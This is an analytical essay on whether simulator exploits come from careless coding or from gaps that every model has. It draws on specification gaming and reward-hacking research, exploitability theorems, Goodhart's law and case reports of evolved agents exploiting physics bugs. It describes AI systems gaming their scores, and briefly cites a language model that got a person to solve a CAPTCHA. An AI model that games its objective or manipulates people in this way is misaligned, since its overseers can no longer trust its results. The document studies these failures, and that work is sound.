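# Simulator exploits: careless implementation or a gap in every model?

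## The two readings and what each predicts

A simulator exploit is behaviour that scores well in a simulation only because the simulation differs from the thing it models. A *simulator* is a program that computes how a system, such as a robot or a game world, changes over time. An *emulator* reproduces the behaviour of particular hardware, such as an old games console, so that software for that hardware can run elsewhere. Researchers train and test artificial agents in both, largely because the agents need so many trials. The Sussex roboticist Nick Jakobi estimates in *Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* that a typical evolutionary run takes hundreds of thousands of trials, far more than anyone wants to carry out on a physical robot.

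These trials are used for *search*, which means trying many candidates and keeping those that score best. An evolutionary algorithm copies its best candidates with small random changes and scores the copies. Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, a rule for choosing an agent's action in each state, to favour actions that have brought reward. Tree search looks ahead along possible sequences of moves. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical use: to find a gait for a legged robot, an evolutionary algorithm scores each controller by how far the robot walks before it falls, then breeds from those that got farthest. Because the algorithm selects only on the score, distance gained through a fault in the simulated physics counts as much as distance walked.

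Reports of exploits go back to the 1990s, and people have drawn two lessons from them. The *implementation reading* is that exploits come from a few careless coding errors and will stop once programmers patch those errors. A debugged simulator would then be safe to search. The *systematic reading* is that every finite model differs from what it models and that sufficient search will find an exploitable difference, so debugging would never make a simulator safe to search.

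### Coding errors, modelling gaps and the cases in between

In an invented example, a designer wants a small cart to reach a flag on the far side of a long wall as fast as possible. The simulator updates the cart's position ten times a second and checks at each update whether the cart is inside the wall. If it is, the cart sticks there and the run counts as 60 seconds. The wall is 20 centimetres thick and the cart's top speed is 3 metres a second. Driving round the end of the wall, with some braking for the corners, takes 14 seconds, and a real cart could do the same.

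The search finds a 3-second run that goes straight through the wall. At top speed the cart travels 30 centimetres between updates, which is more than the wall's thickness. From a suitable starting point, it is in front of the wall at one update and behind it at the next, so no check finds it inside. This cannot happen at 2 metres a second or less.

Suppose the designer's plan makes the wall 20 metres long, but somebody typed 2. Search will find a quick route around the shortened wall. This is a *coding error*, because the program does not match its design. Suppose the plan also assumes, to keep the physics simple, that tyres never skid. The cart can then take the corners at full speed and finish in 12 seconds, where a real cart would slide off the course. This is a *modelling gap*, because the program matches its design but the designer left out skidding.

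The run through the wall is harder to place. Every line of the program is as the designer intended, and yet most programmers who saw a cart pass through a wall would call it a bug. Time steps that are too coarse produce many such borderline cases, and the arithmetic of the simplest stepping rule, the Euler method, makes the reason visible. The rule assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant throughout each step of length *h*. For a weight on a spring with position *x*, velocity *v* and angular frequency *ω*, it gives

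new *x* = *x* + *hv*,  new *v* = *v* − *hω*²*x*.

Squaring and adding yields

(new *v*)² + *ω*²(new *x*)² = (1 + *h*²*ω*²)(*v*² + *ω*²*x*²).

A frictionless spring would conserve the weight's energy, which is proportional to *v*² + *ω*²*x*². In the program, this energy grows by a factor of 1 + *h*²*ω*² at every step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing (*ω* = 1) gains about 1% of energy per second, too little to notice. A swing ten times as fast multiplies its energy by 2.7 every second. Lehman and colleagues report that evolved swimming creatures drew free energy from an Euler integrator by twitching small body parts. They call this a bug, although nothing in their account suggests that the formula was coded incorrectly.

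One workable rule is to compare the simulator's behaviour with its design. A drift of more than a millimetre is a coding error if the design required positions correct to a millimetre, but a modelling gap if the design specified only the Euler method with a time step of a hundredth of a second. Few research simulators have designs this explicit, so two honest people could sort the same list of exploits differently. They could then disagree about the implementation reading, which depends on the share of exploits that are coding errors.

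Two similar kinds of case fall outside the definition of a simulator exploit. In the first, the reward is wrong but the simulator is accurate. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was meant to stack a red block on a blue one and was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face. It flipped the red block over, which would have earned the same reward on a real table. The paper counts both such cases and simulator faults as "specification gaming", so the roughly 60 examples Krakovna and colleagues had collected by 2020 are not a count of simulator exploits. The second kind involves emulators. If a console game had a flaw on its original hardware, an emulator that reproduces the flaw is accurate, and an agent that benefits from it has exploited the game rather than the emulator.

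### What each reading claims

The implementation reading makes three claims: that coding errors cause exploits, that there are few such errors, and that patching ends the exploits. (A *patch* is any change to the simulator, its constraints or its scoring that removes a known exploit.) Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A big physics engine may contain thousands of coding errors, in which case the reading is right about the cause but wrong that patching ends the exploits, since programmers would still be patching years later. A patch can also work when the cause is a modelling gap rather than a coding error. In the cart example, the designer can close the gap for good by adding skidding tyres.

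The systematic reading also consists of three claims: every model has a gap (existence); ordinary search, at the scale people really run, finds one (reach); and behaviour that uses the gap scores higher than any legitimate solution the search would otherwise have settled on (payoff).

The claim that a gap always exists is nearly trivial for robots. A program stores numbers to a finite precision and includes a finite list of effects, and a physical robot is subject to more effects than any such list contains. The claim is less obvious for emulators, because a console chip is itself a finite digital device and a sufficiently careful program might reproduce its logic completely. Chess is fully defined by its rules, so a program that implements them correctly leaves nothing out.

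A sceptic can therefore consistently accept that gaps exist, at least for physical systems, while denying that search will reach them and that exploiting them will improve the score. Whether search reaches a gap depends on how many starting positions and action sequences lead to it. At top speed the cart jumps the 20-centimetre wall from one starting position in three, so a handful of random tries will find the gap. If the wall were 29.9 centimetres thick, the figure would be one in three hundred, and gaps that open only after a precise sequence of a thousand actions may be beyond any search that anyone would run. A gap within reach may still have no payoff. The cart simulator also omits the moon's gravity, for example, but exploiting that omission would never improve a lap time. On this view, most gaps are equally useless, and the few with a large payoff are mistakes that a more careful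 programmer would have avoided. Theorems on imperfect models concern how large the payoff can be, and they need some measure of how large the model's errors are.

### Who argues for the systematic reading

The best-known statement of the existence claim comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002): "All non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky." By an abstraction he means a simplification that hides complicated machinery. His main example is TCP, the internet protocol that is supposed to deliver data reliably even though it runs on top of another protocol, IP, that loses and scrambles data. TCP hides the losses by checking and resending, but it can't do this if the cable is cut. A simulator is an abstraction of the system it models, so the law applies to it too. But Spolsky's leaks are nuisances that programmers run into by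 accident, such as an array that takes far longer to read in one direction than in the other, or a database query thousands of times slower than a logically equivalent one. No search process looks for these leaks and nobody profits from them, and the essay doesn't address reach or payoff.

A reply on Coding Horror's *All Abstractions Are Failed Abstractions* disputes even the existence claim. It calls the law "overly dogmatic", arguing that classes for arbitrarily large integers give the same results whatever multiplication the processor has built in. The exception is fair but narrow. It applies to integer arithmetic and chess, which have complete definitions that a program can meet, but not to the motion of a robot's foot on gravel.

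Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument concerns which behaviours a system can find and how well they score. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on a website about AI alignment, considers a system whose best available behaviour is *X*. The programmers dislike *X* and add a penalty *P* that covers it. The next-best behaviour may then be *X′*, the one most like *X* that does not trigger *P*, because whatever made *X* score well probably makes similar behaviours score well too. The programmers penalise *X′*, which seems to work until the system improves, gains more options and finds another behaviour like *X*. A companion entry, *Patch resistance*, describes problems that simple fixes "just regenerate" in another place. It adds that such problems are not necessarily unsolvable.

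Yudkowsky was writing about the goals of advanced AI systems, and his argument applies only partly to simulators. The patches he describes forbid outcomes without removing their cause. A simulator's programmers could do the same by banning speeds above 2.4 metres a second near the wall, but the cart would still get through from one starting position in six. They can also rewrite the check to test whether the cart's path between two updates crossed the wall, which prevents the exploit at every speed. So the argument predicts that exploits will recur where programmers patch symptoms, but it is much weaker where they repair the physics.

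The systematic reading also requires a rich domain, meaning one where the neighbours of *X* are too many and too irregular to list. In idealised tic-tac-toe, no other square works almost like the centre, so banning the centre leaves nothing more to patch. *Rich domain* places cases on a scale from logical tic-tac-toe through chess, Go and the internet to the real world. The test is whether a domain's known mechanics allow anyone to prove that some event cannot happen. Simulators are hard to place on this scale. Their state spaces are far too large to check exhaustively, but their mechanics are written down in full, and a programmer can sometimes prove a bound, for example that no collision adds energy. The systematic reading should be weakest for simulators with such proofs.

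A commenter named Paul, replying to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, accepts most of this but draws a different conclusion. He thinks nobody sensible will build systems that maximise something explicit and then rule out bad solutions one at a time, because the approach "looks totally doomed". Whatever its merits for advanced AI, this argument offers little reassurance about simulators, because in many of the experiments that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers routinely maximise an explicit score and close holes as they turn up.

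Krakovna and colleagues come closest to stating the systematic reading for simulators specifically. They write that "the underlying problem isn't the bug itself but a failure of abstraction", meaning a wrong assumption about the domain that an agent can exploit. Similarly, the designer of a traffic-routing system might assume, without thinking about it, that the routing infrastructure has no security holes. They also argue that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution, while a poorer one would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. This is a testable prediction about search strength. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extends the case to current systems with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. It concludes that unexpected behaviour is "commonplace in modern AI" and that large models trained on internet data have not eliminated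 it. However, it mostly covers cases outside simulators, and anecdotes chosen because they are striking cannot show how often systems behave as expected.

### Who argues for the implementation reading

Hardly anyone defends the full implementation reading under their own name. It appears mostly in the work of opponents, who describe it in order to answer it. Krakovna and colleagues write that simulator exploits may at first sight seem "amusing but less interesting", and irrelevant to a real world "where there are no simulator bugs", but they name nobody who thinks so. A forum comment under *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* comes closer to a defence. The commenter argues that people who write patches know their system well enough to tell when to fix the underlying model and how to write a fairly general patch, but is discussing chatbots and gives no examples. Another commenter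 there cites an opposing example, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko, which found nearby strategies after rule changes in a naval wargame.

Lehman and colleagues provide better evidence for the sceptic, though they do not argue the sceptic's case. They grant that physics simulations "rarely mimic the real world exactly" and that search sometimes amplifies the difference. But they discuss these cases under the heading "Unintended Debugging" and count them as a benefit, since exploits reveal hidden faults that researchers then fix. They say that after the swimming and jumping simulations were patched, the creatures evolved to move without violating physics. But the same collection includes a physics model that yielded a second exploit after its first patch. The 32 anecdotes are a "greatest hits" selection from 90 submissions, so a simulator that caused no problems had little chance of being included.

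The most serious scepticism comes from roboticists who know their simulators are flawed. They speak of the *reality gap*, the loss of performance when behaviour developed in simulation runs on the real machine. Jakobi accepts that the gap exists and sets out sufficient conditions for evolved controllers to transfer anyway. He simulates only the features that the task needs and randomises everything else, so that a controller which relies on an unrealistic detail cannot score reliably. The cart shows why this could work. If every run starts from a random distance, the dash through the wall succeeds one time in three and otherwise takes 60 seconds, for an average of 41. The legitimate route takes 14 seconds every time, so it scores better. The gap is still there and search still reaches it, but exploiting it no longer improves the score. The method requires the designer to know which features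 to randomise.

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis (2017), in *20 Years of Reality Gap*, say that they crossed the gap in many experiments. They want future simulators to estimate how reliable each score is, so that search can avoid behaviour the simulator models badly. They fully accept that the gap exists but are sceptical about the payoff, and their proposal would make little sense if debugging alone were enough.

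Other practitioners are less optimistic. In Robohub's *Robot simulators and why I will probably reject your paper* (2014), a reviewer wrote that he would probably reject papers that claim an algorithm works based on simulation alone. A press release from IRIDIA, a robotics laboratory in Brussels, describes a comparison in which most of the evolved neural controllers performed well in simulation and all performed unsatisfactorily on real robots. It recommends simpler control software, which is less able to specialise to the simulator. Poor transfer alone does not prove an exploit, though. A controller may fail on the real robot because it is brittle, without having benefited from any particular error in the simulator.

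### Five tests

Some observations that look decisive fit both readings. The systematic reading predicts new exploits after a patch, but a program with very many coding errors would produce them too. Falling payoffs are also ambiguous. A thorough search returns the most profitable exploit first, so a patch that only removes that exploit can only leave others that are equally or less profitable. Both readings are therefore consistent with a decline, but they differ on whether it ends above or below the payoff of honest solutions.

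Comparing simulators written by separate teams helps to distinguish a coding error from a shared approximation, provided that neither team copied the other's code. If there are few coding errors, a stronger search should soon run out of exploits, but a very buggy program could keep producing them for a long time, as a systematic gap would. The test on correct code gives the clearest evidence of the five, because undiscovered coding errors cannot explain the result. It is also the hardest to run, because someone has to establish that the code is correct.

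| Test | Implementation reading predicts | Systematic reading predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Do new exploits appear after patching? | A few at most, then none, however long the search continues | Yes, patch after patch, given enough search |
| Do later exploits pay less? | Yes, and honest solutions soon score best | Perhaps, but they go on outscoring honest solutions |
| Do independent implementations share them? | Rarely, since each team makes its own slips | Often, where teams chose the same approximations |
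| Do they survive when the code is correct? | No | Yes |
| Does stronger search find more? | Only until the few errors run out | Yes, including exploits that weaker search missed |

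## Theory: when an imperfect model can be exploited, and by how much

There are theorems about two of the systematic reading's three claims, existence and payoff, but hardly any about the third, reach. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty and colleagues, 2026) has the most direct result, and it compares a simulator with reality as two sets of probabilities over the same states. Work on selection, much of it from outside robotics, estimates how the payoff grows with the number of candidates.

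### Value inversions

Bhamidipaty and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. A system is always in one of finitely many states, and at each step the agent takes one of finitely many actions and receives a reward. The *transition model* gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Policies may randomise, so a policy is a list of probabilities, one for each action in each state. The *value* of a policy is the total reward it collects on average, where a reward *t* steps ahead is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ for some discount factor *γ* below 1.

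The simulator has the same states, actions and rewards as reality but its own transition model, so every policy has two values, a real one and a simulated one. A *value inversion* is a pair of policies in which one has the higher value in reality and the other has the higher value in the simulator. The cart's dash through the wall and its drive round the end form such a pair, because the dash beats the drive by 11 seconds in the simulator but ends at the wall in reality. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the two transition models exploitable if any inversion exists.

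Their Theorem 1 gives three conditions under which an inversion must exist. Both models must be non-trivial, meaning that each gives at least two policies different values. They must also be non-equivalent, meaning that they don't rank all the policies identically. Finally, the set of policies must contain an open subset, which roughly means that some policy stays in the set under any small enough change to its probabilities. Corollary 1 applies the theorem to simulators and shows that every non-trivial, non-equivalent pair of transition models is exploitable on any such policy set. Discarding the bad policies doesn't prevent exploitation, because the policies within any fixed margin of the best one still contain an open subset. The set of almost deterministic policies also contains one.

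The paper's title claims slightly more than its theorem. A simulator in which every policy earns 5% too much is imperfect, but it ranks the policies correctly, so it has no inversions. The theorem shows that if the simulator's ranking differs from the real one at all, it must put a worse policy above a better one somewhere. The two rankings cannot differ only because the simulator gives equal scores to some policies that differ in reality.

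The proof is easiest for policies that can toss a coin at the start and remember the result. Suppose there were no inversion. Then one policy would be best in both the simulator and reality, another would be worst in both, and a biased coin could choose between them. For any third policy, there is in each case some chance of choosing the best policy that makes the coin toss worth exactly as much as the third policy. If that chance is 40% in the simulator and 60% in reality, a fair coin beats the third policy in the simulator and loses to it in reality. This is an inversion, which contradicts the assumption. The two chances must therefore agree for every policy, so the rankings are identical.

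For policies without such a memory, Bhamidipaty and colleagues use gradients. A policy's gradient in a model is the direction of change in its probabilities that raises its value fastest in that model. Suppose a cart's policy brakes with one probability before the first corner and another before the second. In the simulator, raising the braking probability by one percentage point adds 2 points of reward at the first corner and 1 at the second. In reality, it adds 1 at the first and 2 at the second. More braking at either corner is therefore better in both the simulator and reality. But raising the probability by one percentage point at the first corner and lowering it by one at the second increases the policy's simulated value by 1 and reduces its real value by 1. The policies before and after this change form an inversion.

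A change of this kind exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions. If they instead pointed the same way throughout the open subset, Bhamidipaty and colleagues show that the two models would rank all policies identically, which the theorem's conditions exclude. Their argument relies on the value being a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's probabilities, because a relation of this kind between two such functions also holds outside a small region if it holds throughout that region.

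### Finite sets of policies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) contains an earlier, analogous theorem about rewards. It holds the transition model fixed and varies the reward function. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and it proves the same impossibility for policy sets that contain an open subset.

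Their result for finite sets is more hopeful. For any true reward, there is another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it and never reverses a pair. In one example, a robot can clean any selection of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a selection with a higher score is never worse under the true reward. Rewarding it for only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning the attic alone then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

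Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that this theorem needs an additional technical condition, which is easy to satisfy, and that the theorem has no counterpart for transition models. The proof for rewards gradually turns a reward function into its opposite and stops at the first tie. A transition model has no such opposite because its entries are probabilities, which cannot be negative.

Their counterexample is a task with two states, each with one right action. It compares a policy that is always right, one that is always wrong and one that is right in only one state. These policies rank in the same order under every possible transition model. No non-equivalent pair of models exists here, so a theorem promising a safe non-equivalent pair would be false. The example hardly supports Bhamidipaty and colleagues' description of exploitation as something that "persists even in finite policy sets",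 because no simulator of this task, however bad, could mislead a search over those three policies. Whether some simple condition guarantees safety for finite policy sets in general is still an open question.

A computer stores probabilities to finite precision, so it can represent only finitely many policies. This limit offers little protection, because an inversion requires strict inequalities and value varies continuously. Any pair of policies close enough to the inverted pair is therefore inverted too, and with fine enough rounding the computer can represent such a pair.

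### The safe horizon

Because an inversion may be too small to matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also define *ε*-exploitability. Two models are *ε*-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than *ε*. Whether this can happen depends on how wrong the simulator is and how far ahead the agent plans.

For the error, take a state and an action and compare the two models' probabilities for the next state. Some share of the probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, and *δ* is the largest such share over all states and actions. For planning, the relevant quantity is the effective horizon, 1/(1 − *γ*). If a run ended with probability 1 − *γ* after each step, this would be its average length. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the models cannot be *ε*-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is no longer than the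 *safe horizon*

*H* = [(1 + *ε*) + √((1 − *ε*)² + 4*ε*/*δ*)] / 2.

Take *ε* = 0.5, half the maximum reward for a single step. If the simulator misplaces at most a thousandth of the probability at any step (*δ* = 0.001), the safe horizon is about 23 steps. At *δ* = 0.00001 it is about 224 steps, so a model a hundred times as accurate has a safe horizon only ten times as long. At *δ* = 1 it is 1.5 steps. The cart simulator updates ten times a second, so 23 steps last 2.3 seconds. The honest route takes 140 steps, and a safe horizon that long would require a *δ* of about 1 in 39,000.

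The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a bound that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002 on how far a single policy's value can differ between two models. Its original version lets each step misplace a fresh share of the probability, and these shares soon add up to more than there is to misplace. With an effective horizon of 100 steps and *δ* = 0.05, it allows a difference of 495, although no policy can earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much of the two models' probability still coincides. Each step preserves at least a share 1 − *δ* of it, so at least (1 − *δ*)ᵗ is left after *t* steps. If the rewards are the same in both models, a policy's two values at effective horizon *n* then differ by at most

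*B* = *n* − *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*δ*).

In the same example this is 83. Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound holds for all pairs of models.

If two models rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than *ε*, the errors in the two policies' values add up to more than 2*ε*. Neither error can exceed *B*, so *B* must be greater than *ε*. The safe horizon *H* is the horizon at which *B* equals *ε*.

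The bound also limits how much real value a search can lose. The simulator may underrate the truly best policy by at most *B* and overrate the policy it ranks highest by at most *B*. As Lobel and Parr spell out, the real value of the policy it ranks highest is therefore at most 2*B* below that of the best policy. At 23 steps and *δ* = 0.001, the loss is at most about 1 unit of reward out of 23. This limit holds for search of any strength, so it strongly supports sceptics about payoff.

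The bound on lost reward loosens quickly as the horizon grows. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example that reaches this bound exactly. An agent earns 1 per step in a good state until it falls into a bad state, where it stays and earns nothing. One button is safe and the other causes a fall with probability *δ*, but the simulator has the two swapped. With *δ* = 0.001 and a horizon of 23 steps, choosing the wrong button loses about half a unit of reward. With a horizon of 224 steps it loses 41 units out of 224, so a roughly tenfold longer horizon makes the loss from the same error about eighty times as large.

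Since *δ* is the worst error anywhere, one gross bug voids the guarantee. If a game has a million states and the simulator gets a single move in one of them completely wrong, then *δ* = 1 and the safe horizon is 1 + *ε* steps, even if the rest of the code is perfect. This caution is justified because a search can look for policies that reach the faulty state and return to it as often as possible.

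The measure has a different weakness for physics because it captures how often the next state is wrong but not by how much. When the simulator and the real system are both deterministic, *δ* is 0 if their next states match and 1 if they differ, however small the difference. Lobel and Parr mention related work that bounds compounding errors in smooth models. A useful guarantee for a physics engine would probably have to take that approach.

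Actual inversions can be much smaller than the bound. Bhamidipaty and colleagues calculate both for four pairs of models of a three-state system with an effective horizon of 10 steps, so that no policy is worth more than 10:

| Simulated model | *δ* | Largest inversion | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every policy the same value | 0.40 | 0 | 7.83 |
| Ranks the policies correctly | 0.14 | 0 | 5.58 |
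| Exploitable, first example | 0.81 | 0.66 | 8.79 |
| Exploitable, second example | 0.64 | 4.35 | 8.52 |

The model in the second row blends the real model with completely random jumps at a weight of 30%. The error is large, but it affects the policies evenly and doesn't change their order. Of the two exploitable models, the one with the larger *δ* has a much smaller inversion. How much an error can be exploited therefore depends less on its size than on which policies benefit from it.

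### What the theorems leave open

The theorems apply whatever the source of the error, since a mistyped probability and a deliberately coarse approximation are both differences between two transition models. Someone who holds the implementation reading can therefore accept Theorem 1 and add that inversions will exist only until programmers fix the last bug. The theorem supports the systematic reading only if the bug-free simulator still ranks policies differently from reality, which is very likely for a robot but false for a correct chess program.

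Both models must also share one state space, which excludes the clearest kind of modelling gap, an omitted variable. Suppose a real cart's grip depends on tyre temperature, which the simulator doesn't represent. The real cart then has no fixed transition probabilities over the simulator's states, because the same position and speed can lead to different outcomes at different temperatures. Adding temperature to both models and holding it constant in the simulated one would give them a shared state space, but a policy that can't sense temperature has to act the same at every temperature. The set of such policies contains no open subset of the set of all policies, so the theorem does not apply to them. Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave partly observed systems and continuous systems to future work.

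Small controllers raise the same difficulty. A neural network with fifty adjustable weights, controlling a system with a million states, can produce only a fifty-dimensional family of policies in a space of at least a million dimensions. That family contains no open subset of the space. Inversions may well exist within the family, but Theorem 1 does not prove it.

Whether a search would ever reach an exploitable pair of policies is also an open question. The theorem guarantees only that the two models rank at least one pair in opposite orders, and that pair may be of no interest. For example, two clumsy routes might take the real cart 20.0 and 20.1 seconds, with the order reversed in the simulator. The models would then be exploitable, but a search for the fastest route would discard both routes. Considering only near-optimal policies removes such pairs, but the performance of the remaining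 policies can then differ by no more than the chosen margin in whichever model defines "near-optimal". Skalse and colleagues similarly write of rewards that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking", and call for experiments.

### Selection among many candidates

A simulator whose errors average out to zero will still overestimate the winner of a search. Each candidate's simulated score is its real score plus an error, so picking the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in business decisions, where anyone who takes value estimates at face value and chooses the best-looking option should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. With equally good options and independent normal errors, the winner's estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations for three options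 and about 2 for thirty. Roboticists have measured the same effect, which they call simulation optimisation bias.

The effect is weaker when the candidates' true values differ widely, because a much better option usually wins despite the errors. Smith and Winkler reported in a correction (2007) that a mistake in their simulation model had produced wrong figures for the expected disappointment, but this qualitative pattern held.

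Search in a simulator involves far more than thirty options. Suppose all candidates are equally good in reality and their errors are independent. The winner is then the one with the largest error, and the expected size of that error depends on how the errors are distributed. In the table, the power law has exponent 2, so the chance that an error exceeds *x* falls as 1/*x*². The units differ between columns, so the columns can be compared only by how fast their values grow from top to bottom.

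| Candidates | Largest normal error (standard deviations) | Largest power-law error (multiples of the smallest possible error) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 18 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1,772 |

If the errors are normally distributed, searching ten thousand times as much less than doubles the winner's error. Under the power law, every hundredfold increase in search multiplies it by ten. Jakobi's typical evolutionary run has hundreds of thousands of trials, so with normally distributed errors the winner's error would be between four and five standard deviations. That is tolerable if the standard deviation is small.

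Real search departs from this arithmetic because its candidates are related. An evolutionary algorithm that finds a gait with a slightly inflated score will breed from it, and the offspring inherit the error and may enlarge it. When using a gap a little raises the score a little, as with the energy that swimming creatures gained from an Euler integrator, search can reach the exploit through small improvements, much faster than random sampling would find it. Search loses this advantage when the gap adds nothing to the score until the behaviour is exactly right.

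### Heavy and light error tails

An error distribution has a light tail if errors quickly become rarer as they get larger, as normal errors do, and a heavy tail if they become rarer slowly, as power-law errors do. Theorists have studied how tails affect selection under the heading of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models a measured score as the true score plus an independent error, and examines how the two scores are related among the candidates with the highest measured scores.

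With normal errors, the correlation between simulated and true scores among top candidates fades extremely slowly as selection becomes stricter. With power-law errors and a true score that has a maximum, stricter selection at first raises the true score of the chosen candidates, then lowers it sharply to the average of candidates chosen at random. If simulated and true scores have an overall correlation of 0.99, selection with normal errors stays useful up to about one candidate in fifty billion, by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's approximate formula. For power-law errors, their rule of thumb is to select no more strictly than the top 14%.

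These figures also depend on the distribution of the true score. If the true score has a heavier tail than the error, exceptional measured scores mostly come from exceptional candidates, and selection keeps working. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) calls this case benign. It is unlikely to apply to robots, because real physics limits how fast a given machine can walk, while a faulty simulation may impose no limit on its simulated speed.

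In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) reach a matching result by a different route. If errors are independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, selecting for ever higher measured scores eventually yields candidates no better on average than unselected ones. With independent, light-tailed errors, true quality keeps rising, provided it has no upper limit. The paper also examines the scores that learned reward models assign to text. Rewards for 16,000 sequences generated by a language model looked approximately normal, and a search for token sequences with extreme rewards found only small gains. One test on random text was ambiguous. These findings can't be assumed to hold for physics engines, whose errors neither Kwa and colleagues nor El-Mhamdi and Hoang measured.

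The weakest assumption in this work is that the error is independent of the true score. It implies that heavy selection can at worst leave a candidate of average quality. Simulator exploits can do worse than that, as when a cart drives into a wall at full speed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that when the error's tail is heaviest for the worst candidates, selection can lower the true score without limit, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the independence assumption and includes a case where the true score falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the tail alone does not determine the damage.

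In a toy simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, one wrong parameter is enough to make a model exploitable. An algorithm recommends content to a user whose taste drifts towards whatever the algorithm has already shown. The test version of this user gives the original taste ten times its proper weight. Across 100,000 settings of the algorithm, test scores and true scores have a correlation of 0.8, but the setting with the best test score, 61,099, has a true score of 986, when a true score of 56,539 was available. The code works and only the parameter's value is wrong, so this is a modelling gap. El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against treating the example as compelling evidence about practice.

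In a simplified picture, careless implementation and unavoidable modelling gaps produce different distributions of error. A few coding errors in an otherwise accurate simulator would leave most candidates with tiny errors and a handful with huge ones, so the distribution would look heavy-tailed until somebody fixed those few. A search's gain would jump when it found one. If one behaviour in 100,000 triggers a bug, a hundred random candidates have a 0.1% chance of finding it, and a million are almost certain to. Approximations that affect every step, such as slightly wrong friction, should behave differently, because many small independent errors add up to something close to a normal distribution. If this picture holds, the implementation explanation is right about where the large gains come from, because once programmers have fixed the gross errors, searching even a million candidates gains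 only about five standard deviations of a small error.

The picture fails when approximations compound. Even without a coding error, the Euler method makes a spring's energy grow exponentially, at a rate that depends on how fast the spring swings. Suppose that growth rates vary among candidates and follow an exponential distribution with mean *r* per second. After *T* seconds, the chance that a candidate's energy has grown by more than a factor *x* is *x* to the power −1/(*rT*). This is a power law whose tail gets heavier the longer the simulation runs.

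A heavy tail is thus compatible with either cause, but patching exploits one after another could show whether it comes from a few gross errors or a true power law. If five bugs account for all the large errors, the gain from the best remaining exploit drops sharply after the fifth patch. In a power law with exponent 2, the *k*-th largest error is typically about 1/√*k* times the largest. After ten patches, the best remaining exploit would still gain about 30% as much as the first, and cutting the gain to a tenth would take about a hundred patches. This calculation assumes that each patch removes a single exploit, but replacing the Euler method with a better integrator can remove many related exploits at once.

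## Case reports: what happened after the exploit was found

Most of the evidence about what follows a patch comes from researchers' stories about their own experiments, and the best-documented stories are in two collections. Lehman and colleagues released theirs as a preprint in 2018 and published it in the journal *Artificial Life* in 2020. They asked for anecdotes on the mailing lists of digital evolution, the field that studies evolution inside computers, and made the contributors of each chosen story co-authors. The accounts are therefore first-hand, although some describe work more than twenty years old.

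Dharna and colleagues, who include two organisers of the earlier collection, extended the search to the rest of machine learning. They posted a call on social media and wrote directly to researchers who might have a story, including people who had already told them one. Sixteen of their 26 anecdotes are new, and the other ten come from published papers, interviews and blog posts.

A minority of the entries in each collection concern simulators. Lehman and colleagues list six entries under the heading for exploited bugs. Dharna and colleagues list six under "Exploiting Environmental Weaknesses", but these include a physical circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers, an agent trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom, and a language model that got a person to solve a CAPTCHA.

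The two teams also classify similar behaviour differently. Lehman and colleagues count a simulated six-legged robot that flipped over and walked on its elbows as a valid solution. Dharna and colleagues call the same gait an exploit and compare it to a simulated humanoid that slid along on its hips. Neither team reports that the physics was wrong in these cases, so the cases are not evidence about simulator errors.

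### Simulated bodies

In the best-known case, from 1994, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that drove their joints. He scored the land creatures by average speed over ten simulated seconds, and evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that gained speed by falling over. Such a creature would fall in the real world too, so the fault lay in the scoring. Sims then gave each creature time to settle before he began measuring its speed.

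Two other problems came from the simulator. The swimmers that twitched small body parts drew energy from the Euler method's drift. The jumpers used an error in the collision code that threw a creature into the air when two corners of its own body touched in a certain way. Sims patched both problems, and the creatures went on to evolve many ways of moving that broke no physical law. Lehman and colleagues write that the simulator "first" used the Euler method, which suggests that Sims switched to a better integrator.

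As the implementation reading predicts, evolution favored legitimate movement once he repaired the two faults. But the evidence from after the repair is thin, because Lehman and colleagues don't give the number of later runs or describe any check for smaller energy gains. A creature that got 5% of its speed from a leftover integration error would just have looked like a good swimmer.

Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how short its time steps needed to be. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. Evolution produced bodies with only a few cells, which made the steps long. The lowest cells then sank into the ground between updates, the engine pushed them out again, and the robots moved across the floor by vibrating.

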